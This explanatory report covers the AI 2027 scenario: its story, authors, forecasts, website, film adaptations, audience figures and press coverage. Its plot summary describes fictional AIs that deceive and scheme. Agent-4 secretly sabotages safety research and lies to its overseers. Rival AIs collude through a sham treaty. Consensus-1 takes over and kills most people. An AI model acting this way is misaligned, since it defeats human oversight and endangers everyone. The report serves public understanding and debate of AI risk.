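# How the AI 2027 scenario was received and what influence it had

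## What AI 2027 says and who wrote it

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about AI systems that overtake human ability in about three years. The AI Futures Project, a small US nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published it online on 3 April 2025. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy software assistants and splits in late 2027 into two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, a small group of people keeps control of it. Five supplements give the numerical forecasts behind the story, covering computing power, the arrival of fully automated programming, the speed of progress after that, the goals AIs might have, and security. The scenario soon reached readers outside AI forecasting, including newspaper journalists and, reportedly, the vice president of the United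 States.

### The story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, an American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The company is fictional, to avoid singling out a real developer. OpenBrain focuses on building AIs that are good at AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster, so a week of work with AI achieves what would take a week and a half without it. Each model then helps build the next. Forecasters call this loop an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes rapid because AI does the research that improves AI.

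China, short of advanced chips, pools its best researchers and much of its computing power around a single company, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3, which automates programming. The company runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because research is also limited by things other than coding. By September, Agent-4 is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

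An appendix dates four milestones along this path, as they fall in the race ending:

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all the thinking work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 |
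| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks and, outside a few checkable subjects, could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 secretly sabotages safety research so that it can make its successor loyal to itself and not to the company. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October 2027. After a public outcry, the White House sets up a joint Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using the system. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. The committee splits 6–4, and the scenario's two endings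 differ in which side has the majority.

In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust by being extremely useful. The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military to arm against the other, then propose a peace treaty that replaces both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Both systems are misaligned, so the treaty is really a bargain between the AIs. Consensus-1 waits until robots can run the economy without people, and in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons.

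The slowdown ending depends on a pause of a few months. OpenBrain cuts the Agent-4 copies off from one another, brings in outside researchers, catches the system lying and shuts it down. It then trains less capable models whose reasoning people can read in plain English. To protect the American lead, the president shuts down the rival US projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and follows human orders. China does not pause and ends up with a misaligned AI that betrays its own government. By the 2030s there is a world government under clear American control. Ten to twenty executives and officials hold the real power over the AIs, and the story does not say whether they give it up. Even this more hopeful ending is not what the authors want. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the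 launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the likely result of successful alignment "technofeudalism".

### The authors

Much of the project's early credibility rested on Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described the next five years of AI as a story. Kokotajlo and colleagues list what it got right: models that reason in writing before they answer, more computing power spent on running models, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. In his launch post, Alexander also lists some errors. The chip controls came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came.

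Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the post year by year with Kokotajlo and found it "frighteningly accurate". Their conversation also revealed more incorrect predictions. Kokotajlo had expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 and new chip factories to open faster than they did, and had imagined political camps retreating into separate technologies by 2026. He thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

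The record is impressive, but it rests on one post that stops at 2026, and most of the people who vouched for it at the launch were colleagues. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say in an appendix that their forecast is much better grounded up to 2026, where it mostly extends existing trends, than afterwards, when AI starts to speed up AI research. They thought progress from an automated research engineer to superintelligence could be about five times faster or slower than in the scenario. The 2021 post is therefore evidence for the method and the opening chapters, but little evidence for the part that alarmed people.

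The other source of credibility was the way Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He joined its governance staff in 2022 and resigned in 2024, having lost confidence that the company would handle its technology safely. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put about $2 million in shares at risk, though he later confirmed that he had kept them. That June he and other former employees published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Readers of AI 2027 could therefore see him as someone who had worked inside a leading company and had been willing to lose money to speak freely. The episode is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence about the scenario's dates, since his inside knowledge was about a year old when it came out.

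Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. He described the division of labour in a podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, a US research institute, worked on the forecasts of dates and speed. Larsen, who had founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, joined around the middle of 2024. Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, worked part-time on computing power and security.

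Alexander, whose blog had a large following long before AI 2027, joined as a volunteer in October 2024. He spent less time on the project than any of the others, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them engaging, and Lifland thought this probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. The team's website credits him with "the fun parts". He also lent his name to the publicity, and in Astral Codex Ten he compared his podcast appearance with Kokotajlo to a Hollywood actor appearing beside a famine expert. The text was presented on a polished website, but its readability is largely Alexander's work, and a bare set of forecasts would probably not have spread as far.

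### What the authors meant it to do

The authors state on the front page that their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is not a recommendation. They repeat this in two appendices, where they reject many of the choices people make in both branches but say that slowing down is better than racing. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, several times. They wrote the race ending first, which they found most plausible, and then the slowdown ending, from roughly the same premises.

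Lifland gave Filan several reasons for writing a second ending, even though the first is likelier. The team wanted to know what success would look like, and feared that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. They tried for a while to write a good outcome that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but could not find one whose politics seemed realistic. The slowdown ending therefore relies on luck, as the team admits.

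The authors accepted that a detailed story is less probable than a vague one. Lifland put the chance that AIs would develop the particular goals the story gives them at perhaps 10 or 20%. They also couldn't just choose the most likely event at every step. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will write three years in which nothing extraordinary happens, although the chance of at least one such event is about two in three. Including some invented surprises makes the whole story more realistic, even if each one is almost certainly wrong.

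The scenario was also meant to reach a wide audience. Lifland said stories are a good way to do this because people finish them and because they make the danger feel more real than an abstract argument does. The authors invited public disagreement and offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. A forecast meant to persuade can still be a good forecast, but persuasion and accuracy can conflict, and a reader may reasonably ask which of them a vivid passage serves.

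Before publication, the team showed drafts to more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work, according to the scenario's front page. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives the number as "hundreds". Some of these people saw only parts of the text. Those who agreed to be named include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of claims that human-level AI is near. Bengio recommended the scenario but noted that "nobody has a crystal ball".

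This was informal feedback, not peer review. No editor could hold the text back, and the reviewers' comments were not published with it. The people listed had read a draft but did not necessarily agree with its dates. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play governments, companies or AIs.

### Why the title says 2027

In AI forecasting, a timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. The most important level here is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters usually spread their estimate over many years. Two common ways to summarize it are the modal year, which is the most likely year, and the median year, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

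The two differ when the estimate is lopsided, as estimates for AGI generally are. It cannot arrive in the past, but it could take decades. Here is an invented example:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
| 2030 | 9% | 53% |
| 2031 or later | 47%, thinly spread | 100% |

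No other year is more likely than 2027, so 2027 is the mode. The cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030, so 2030 is the median. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still think there is an 80% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year.

When AI 2027 was published, the authors' modal year for AGI was 2027, but their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began, but he moved it later before the work was finished. The team kept the original dates, partly because 2027 was still the mode and partly because moving every event would have required a lot of rewriting. Alexander told readers on launch day to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast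 scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the team considered.

The information was public from the start but easy to miss. The title names one year, and the AI Futures Project later conceded that it had not reported its medians very prominently. In November 2025 the team added a note to the front page to explain the difference between that year and the medians. By then the medians had moved later, and they have since moved slightly earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

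### Reach and influence

Reach is how many people encountered the scenario, counted in visits, views or listening, and a website's counter can measure it. Influence is a change in belief or action that would not have happened without the scenario. Measuring it requires knowing what would have happened if AI 2027 had not been published, which nobody can observe.

The scenario could reach many people without influencing them much. A politician who quotes it may have feared a race with China for years, and a viewer may enjoy the video and forget it. It could also influence people who never read it, such as an official who changes course because an adviser read it. Its influence is hard to isolate because AI itself improved quickly after April 2025, which gave people other reasons to expect AGI sooner. Better evidence comes from people who say what they believed before and after reading, or from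 decisions whose makers name the scenario as a cause, though people are not always reliable about what changed their minds.

Alexander wanted the story either to make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or to get people "talking specifics about why they disagree". By that standard, a critic's detailed scenario of a slower future would count as a success, even if the critic's expectations had not changed.

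## The website, the video versions and their audiences

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 as an interactive web page, and within four months the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the BBC had each turned it into a film. There are good figures for how many people the page and films reached but, as the makers of the most popular film admit, little evidence of what those people did afterwards.

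### The page as a reader meets it

The opening screen has the date, the five authors' names, a language menu, and links to a PDF, an audio version and a video. Four expandable boxes explain what the scenario is, how the authors wrote it, why they think it is valuable and who they are. The story follows under dated headings, beginning with "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents". Numbered footnotes are frequent, with the thirteenth in the first sentence of the second chapter.

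An early chart in AI 2027 compares the computation used to train three models: 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁷ for Agent-1. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are real OpenAI models, but Agent-1 is fictional, and its training takes 200 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Because the chart puts all three on the same scale, Agent-1 looks like the next point in a known trend. This fairly reflects how the early chapters were written, but it also makes it easy to lose track of where the data end.

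On the website, a panel beside the text shows figures that change as the reader scrolls. In their launch post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, Kokotajlo and colleagues copied only the first half of the story and urged people to read it on the website, where "a sliding dashboard" kept the statistics up to date. Within weeks somebody had made a joke of the panel by putting a dancing anime girl in front of it, and a San Francisco bar played the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour". One drawback of the panel is that it gives a single set of numbers for each date, although Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the last stretch to superintelligence could go about five times faster or slower than in the story.

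When the Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4, the page forks and the reader picks an ending. Filan called this "slightly choose-your-own-adventure", and it is the only choice the reader makes. The AI researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which is clever enough to know that it has been caught, lets the committee restrict it without a fight. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 noticed. He also allowed that readers could take the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

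Most of the supporting evidence is on other pages. AI Futures Project's *Research* page links to the five supplements, each of which defends an assumption in the story. The one on computing power, for example, explains how a company could train a model with 1,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 by 2027 and run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants. The takeoff forecast estimates how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then how much faster the AIs available at that stage would make the work. If people needed ten years and AI made research twenty times faster, the step would take six months.

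In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote of the supplements that "a lot of people missed their existence", though he thought they turned a "cool story" into a researched contribution to debate. Many of those who praised or dismissed the scenario were therefore reacting to the story alone.

Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, designed and built the site with help from Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project. Lightcone later claimed about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact and gave the rest to the authors, but it did so in an appeal for about $2 million, which gave it a reason to overstate its share. Austin Chen of Manifund, a website that raises money for charitable projects, provides some outside support for the idea that presentation mattered. Chen saw a preview and was "a bit unimpressed",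 blaming too many people being involved in both the writing and the design, but thought it had become a polished product by launch. The improvement could equally have come from Lightcone's work or from Alexander's rewriting.

### Bets, prizes and early critics

Besides paying for corrections and rival scenarios, Kokotajlo and colleagues offered to bet against anyone who disagreed with a forecast. Many people accepted, and a few weeks after publication the team had confirmed two bets.

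Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The AI 2027 team should expect to profit only if they think the milestone is more likely than not to arrive by then. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would turn out to be less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, judged as of April 2028. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the team needs only about an 11% chance of winning to break even on average. Even at those odds, the team joked in their blog post that they were "basically giving money away to Jan". Accepting his bet shows much less confidence in the scenario than accepting Basch's.

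The sums are small, but a bet with a named judge and a deadline is harder to reinterpret later than a blog post. The authors soon noticed that most of the offers depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. They did not want to bet on the same question repeatedly, so they asked for conditional bets on what would happen if the explosion came.

The AI 2027 team named three earlier stories that would have met their standard for the $2,500 prize, including "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years". They also linked from the site to an alternate branch by David Abecassis, who had given them ideas early on. The first new rival scenario, "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline" by a writer called Yitzi, came within weeks. In it, a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power and push the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The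 team agreed that this could happen. They left such shocks out of their story because each is unlikely by itself, but the chance of at least one was part of their reason for putting the median year later than 2027.

Other critics had read the supplements closely. Steve Newman, a software engineer, argued that the takeoff forecast conflicts with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up only part of a job. If 5% of AI research cannot go any faster, the whole can never go more than twenty times faster, however good AI becomes at the other 95%. The forecast fits about a century of human-only research into about a year, so Newman thought that a single slow step would invalidate it. The authors endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of the work, so no task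 is left for slow humans to do. Progress could still be limited by the computing power needed for experiments, and Greenblatt thought this could be very important. The dispute then depends on how much more a better researcher can learn from the same number of chips, which nobody had measured for superhuman researchers.

Peter Johnson found a more embarrassing problem in the timelines forecast. One of its two models assumed that AI progress would speed up so sharply that the starting point hardly mattered, so even "a sloth with an abacus", in Johnson's words, would reach AGI within a few years. The forecasters admitted that they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty" way and should have been clearer about how much weight it had in their conclusions. They defended the accelerating trend as a real possibility and said they had relied more on the other model.

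Alexander had hoped for exchanges like these, in which critics named the assumption they rejected and the authors had to defend it. Only a few dozen people took part, far fewer than visited the site.

### How many people visited the site

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that the AI 2027 website had "almost a million" visitors in the first few weeks. The AI Futures Project (2025) wrote on its Manifund page that spring that the site had received about a million unique visitors. In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that AI 2027 had been viewed more than 9 million times.

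Visitors and views are different measures, so these figures don't show that the readership grew ninefold. A unique visitor is usually a browser that the counter has not recorded before, so one person with a phone and a laptop can count twice. A view is usually one loading of a page, and somebody who comes back to try the other ending may add several. If each visitor accounted for three views, 9 million views would mean 3 million visitors. Neither count shows whether a person closed the page after a minute or finished both endings and opened the supplements.

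Subscriptions to the team's blog, *AI Futures Project*, are a better indication of lasting interest, because readers have to choose to subscribe. The blog had 5,000 subscribers in spring 2025, which the team attributed to AI 2027. In November 2026, Kokotajlo reported on the blog that it had over 29,000. The team had published much other work by then, so not all of these subscribers can be attributed to the scenario.

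### The 80,000 Hours film

80,000 Hours advises people on careers that address large global problems, and it now concentrates on AI. In 2025 it started a YouTube channel called AI in Context and chose AI 2027 as the subject of the first long film, which came out on 9 July. *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) retells the scenario, includes an interview with Kokotajlo and ends with steps that viewers can take. Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, and Aric Floyd, who presents the film, wanted viewers to come away thinking that superintelligence is plausible, may arrive soon and is not on course to go well. Messinger and Floyd wrote at the launch that they opened with a story because they thought a wide audience would watch one without already knowing or trusting the people telling it.

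They had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The film passed 170,000 on its third day. At the end of the year 80,000 Hours published its costs and results, alongside those of the channel's second film, about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler:

| | AI 2027 film (July 2025) | Grok film (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
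| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

The AI 2027 film had at least 178 times as many views as its makers expected, and its views kept growing. When the channel's third film came out, 80,000 Hours announced that the AI 2027 film had "recently crossed 10M views". 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) dates the third film's release to March 2026.

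The hours watched are more informative than the number of views. The film's 1.4 million hours across 8.9 million views average about 9.4 minutes per view. If that is 29% of the film, the film lasts about 32 or 33 minutes, so the "40 minutes" on 80,000 Hours' launch page, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, seems to be a generous rounding. Many viewers probably left early while others watched to the end. The total hours equal about 2.6 million complete viewings, which is roughly the maximum possible if nobody skipped ahead. The true number must be lower because some of those hours came from partial viewings.

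The film cost about 11 cents per hour watched, or just under 2 cents per view. This figure depends on how 80,000 Hours priced about 450 hours of staff time, which accounts for some $110,000 of the total. Counting only direct spending, the film cost less than 4 cents per hour watched. Both hourly figures are low only because so many people watched the film. With 50,000 views of the same average length, each hour watched would have cost about $20.

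#### Why it did well

The makers attribute the film's success partly to Floyd's charm as a presenter, Phoebe Brooks's cinematic directing, a strong opening and an emotional ending. They also thought the story helped, because people keep watching to find out what happens. They said it was crucial to keep changing the title and thumbnail, the small picture that viewers see before they click. YouTube can show different versions to different people and compare how each one does. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the team makes dozens of variants for each film, most of them after the launch.

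The makers could not test these explanations separately, except for the thumbnails. The Grok film, which the same team made in the same style for slightly more money, is a rough comparison. People who started it watched a larger share, yet it had less than a third of the views. It had been out for three months less, but even after its release the AI 2027 film got more views on most days. That suggests the subject accounted for much of the AI 2027 film's success. Videos about the scenario also did well on other channels. 80,000 Hours described the BBC's film on AI 2027 as an outlier success for the BBC, and the science presenter Mithuna Yoganathan's video did about eight times as well as her average.

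The organisation's own following accounts for few of the film's views. It sent the film to a newsletter list of about 500,000 people, but only 4% of the 8.9 million views, or about 360,000, came from links outside YouTube. Early clicks from the newsletter may have led YouTube to recommend the film. Most viewers found it on YouTube, however, and the share of people who clicked on it rose over time, so people who found it there were more interested than the newsletter readers.

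#### What viewers made of it

Of the viewers who rated the film, 97.3% liked it. Only about 4% of views led to a like, so those who rated it were a small and probably enthusiastic part of the audience. In the comments, people complained that the film was alarmist or too speculative, and that it framed events as a contest between the United States and China. Some thought it overstated what language models can do, since they regarded them as mere prediction tools. Others guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect.

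A few comments describe how the film affected viewers. One person who had already read AI 2027 told Messinger and Floyd that the film was more moving than the text. Clara Torres Latorre criticized it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. She had shown the film to people she knew, and they dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. These are anecdotes, but the second suggests that the film can leave some viewers less inclined to take the subject seriously.

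80,000 Hours wrote that "we don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". Messinger told a questioner that the team had not yet chosen a final measure of success and so did not know how much impact it was having. She had also said that they were not yet trying hard to reach a particular audience, because they first wanted to see whether they could make good videos.

80,000 Hours guessed that an hour of watching might be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it most wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention, but most would not have found the organisation any other way. At 11 cents per hour of viewing, the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost between about 34 cents and $34. The organisation thought even the higher figure compared well with some of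 its other programmes, but the hundredfold range is based on judgement, not on a survey of viewers.

Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by multiplying minutes watched by scores for audience quality, the accuracy of the message and how well it matched what they thought viewers should hear. The AI 2027 film had about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar before these adjustments. Scores of 0.5 on all three would reduce that to about 66. The scores therefore affect the result as much as the viewing figures do, and they are much harder to check.

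The team also had not decided what it wanted viewers to do, though it hoped they would act on what they had learned. Some commenters said the film left them with dread and nothing to do about it. Another objected that its links led to a careers page and then to a job list where three of the top five jobs were at companies trying to build AGI. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they list only jobs they think could do good, and none that advance AI capabilities at the leading companies. For the third film, the team made the next steps clearer and built a new page to help people choose between them.

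### Did the film leave out the caveats?

80,000 Hours promised on the launch page that the film would cover "some criticisms and counterarguments". Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum thought viewers needed much more. They wanted the film to make plain that the scenario depends heavily on its authors' personal judgement, and that viewers who do not share that judgement have little reason to accept the dates. They also wanted it to mention the criticism that the timelines model largely assumes its own result, a stronger form of Johnson's point. Finally, they questioned the model's data, which come from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. METR itself attaches caveats to extrapolating from these data.

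The same critics accused the film of implying that most experts agreed with the scenario. They cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought it unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, and a 2023 survey whose median dates for AGI fell decades after 2027. The 2025 survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because its question was about a method rather than a date, and in AI 2027 the AIs discover new methods. AI has advanced a great deal since both surveys, but they are still relevant to the complaint, which is about how the film represented expert opinion in July 2025.

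Matt Reardon raised a separate objection, that the film did not make an argument, in a critique that 80,000 Hours linked to. He thought the Grok film did better. Messinger and Floyd thought a video arguing that AI could be an existential risk might need more trust from the audience than a story would. One commenter had the opposite intuition, because an argument states its assumptions and lets viewers check them, while a specific set of predictions requires viewers to take the presenter's word. The viewing figures cannot settle this, since they measure whether people kept watching and not whether they were convinced.

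80,000 Hours responded to part of the criticism. In its review of the year, it listed "too speculative" among the complaints but, as Torres Latorre pointed out, did not discuss whether the complaint was right. When it released the third film, based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it explained that the first two had addressed the central message only indirectly and that it wanted to go through a whole argument at least once. The third film includes people with a range of views on the book and some of the makers' disagreements with it. This answers Reardon better than those who wanted more caveats about AI 2027 itself. The first film has also had far more viewers than any correction is likely to get.

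### The BBC and other versions

BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025) is an eight-minute YouTube video released on 1 August 2025. The BBC used AI video tools to illustrate the race ending, then interviewed Gary Marcus, a critic, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario. The next day, BBC News broadcast a 24-minute television episode on the subject by the reporter Joe Tidy, according to TheTVDB's *AI and the Future of Humanity* (2025).

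In the short film, Marcus calls the scenario "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon", but likes it as a vivid prompt to think about regulation and treaties. The narrator reports critics' complaint that AI 2027 does not explain how AI makes such large leaps in ability. The takeoff forecast, whatever its faults, tries to explain this, so the complaint is another sign of how few people read the supplements. Near the end of the film, Larsen describes the scenario's slowdown ending and warns that it leaves a tiny group with enormous power. Viewers who stop watching before then see only the ending in which nearly everyone dies.

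The BBC also altered the dates. In AI 2027 the biological attack comes in mid-2030. The automatic captions to the BBC World Service film place it in "the mid-2030s", and the description under the video puts extinction within a decade of 2027. Three days later, in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, an article for India's *Free Press Journal*, Kanchwala (2025) wrote that a viral paper predicted the destruction of humanity by 2037. The article thus presented one of many possible futures, set in 2030, as a firm prediction for 2037. Some of the scenario's audience know it only through versions like this.

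YouTube channels that specialise in AI had started covering the scenario earlier, in April. Wes Roth went through it page by page, withheld his opinion and asked viewers for theirs, which drew 575 comments. Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, called the scenario a masterpiece but thought it did not go far enough.

The most substantial of these videos was on AI Explained, whose host, Philip, doubted that China would stay behind and thought the public would react more strongly to AIs that could hack on their own than it does in the scenario. His main objection was that AI can do very well on tests long before it is useful at work. Lifland replied in the comments that the timelines forecast estimates how long it takes to close that gap. Philip answered that the forecast left out some causes of the gap. For instance, he argued that an AI would need specialist companies' private data to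 match them, and that these companies have every reason not to share it. He also said that a model that succeeds 80% of the time is far too unreliable to run a cyberattack unsupervised. Neither persuaded the other, but viewers of this video saw the scenario's assumptions debated, which few of the larger audiences did.

Lightcone reported in December 2025 that the two most popular YouTube videos about AI 2027 had about 9 million and 4 million views. The first figure matches the view count of the 80,000 Hours film. Lightcone did not name the second video.

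### Why the numbers do not add up to an audience

The main counts are these:

| What was counted | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the website | almost 1 million | spring 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Views of the website | over 9 million | December 2025 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Hours spent on the 80,000 Hours film | 1.4 million | December 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
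| Views of the 80,000 Hours film | over 10 million | March 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| People who read or watched something about the scenario | around 100 million | December 2025 | Lightcone Infrastructure |

The site's and the film's views total nearly 20 million, but one person can account for several views, so the total is not the number of people AI 2027 reached. A student who watches half the film on a phone, finishes it the next day and then opens the website twice could be recorded as two views of the film, two views of the site and one visitor. Hours watched cannot be added to any of these counts because they measure attention, and they describe the same viewing as the film's views.

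The last row is the table's only estimate of the total audience, excluding podcasts, and it is the least reliable figure. Lightcone called it a best estimate and did not explain how it reached the number, which is nearly eight times the combined views of the two biggest videos. The remaining millions would have to come from news stories, smaller videos and social media posts, where many people may have seen only a headline.

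## Newspaper, magazine and podcast coverage

AI 2027 received newspaper coverage on the day it came out because the authors had given a journalist early access. Over the next two months it reached technology podcasts, conservative talk radio, a national security programme and the opinion section of *The New York Times*. Many of the journalists and hosts told their audiences they were sceptical, but far fewer explained how likely the authors thought the scenario was.

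### Publication day

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, visited the AI Futures Project's office in Berkeley the week before publication. His article appeared on 3 April, and The Star in Malaysia republished it a day later as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Roose called the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction" and explained the four milestones, which Kokotajlo had written on a whiteboard for him. He described the Chinese theft, the models that help build their successors, and Agent-4, which "threatens to go rogue" in late 2027. He presented that as the end of the story, leaving out the committee's vote, the two endings and the biological weapons. The article mentions extinction only because Roose asked what 2030 might look like if things went badly, and Kokotajlo suggested that "the people would be dead".

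Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, a research lab in Seattle, had reviewed the scenario and thought it did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence" or in the way AI was developing. Roose expected powerful AI soon, but wasn't convinced that a superhuman coder would automatically pick up the other skills that general intelligence needs. He also worried that a dramatic story could draw attention away from duller outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well, but he still thought the exercise was worthwhile.

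Roose's article in the *Times* gives only one probability, a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, which Kokotajlo had told him the year before. It gives no probability for the scenario or for AGI by 2027. Roose quoted Kokotajlo predicting AI that is better than people at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", although Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028. Journalists who later reported 2027 as a firm prediction were partly repeating what Kokotajlo, the lead author, had told the *Times*.

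The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many of the leading people in AI, released *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a conversation of more than two and a half hours with Alexander and Kokotajlo, on the same day. Patel "came in skeptical" and told his guests that he had changed his mind about an intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing. He pointed out that each step towards useful agents had been harder than the strongest optimists expected, and that call centres had not yet fired their workers. Alexander replied that forecasters as a group had underestimated the pace of progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date had moved from about 2050 to 2030 in five years. This change doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was wrong, and Alexander acknowledged that the new date might be wrong too.

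Patel also asked why models that had read nearly everything on the internet had not connected two known facts to make a discovery, as somebody once did with magnesium deficiency and migraine. Kokotajlo replied that nobody had trained them to do it. Alexander said that "the median outcome for a forecast like this is being totally humiliated". According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, 166,000 people watched the interview in the first few weeks. Glasp, a site that summarizes videos, later listed 333,200 views.

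### Podcasts in April

Roose also hosts the technology podcast *Hard Fork* with the journalist Casey Newton. Kokotajlo appeared on the episode *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama*, between a segment on President Trump's tariffs and one on whether Meta had cheated on an AI benchmark. The hosts introduced the scenario as "a fascinating new set of predictions".

Kokotajlo also appeared with Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster whose listeners probably overlap little with the readers of Astral Codex Ten. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, writers and serious poker players, discussed the scenario on their podcast *Risky Business*, without its authors as guests. They mostly summarized it, but they disagreed about whether an AI could manipulate people. Silver argued that good poker players learn to resist manipulation. Konnikova thought this was easy at a poker table, where everyone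 is known to be an opponent, but much harder in ordinary life, where people have to stay open to real allies. Kokotajlo and colleagues responded that their forecast does not depend on AI being exceptionally good at manipulation. The story partly supports this, since Agent-5 wins officials over largely by being useful.

Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, brought the scenario to people closer to government. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland for *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), released on 15 April. When Frazier read Farhadi's criticism aloud, Kokotajlo asked whether anyone could point to "anything else that's remotely as good" and invited Farhadi to write a rival scenario. This reply did not address Farhadi's objection, which was about evidence.

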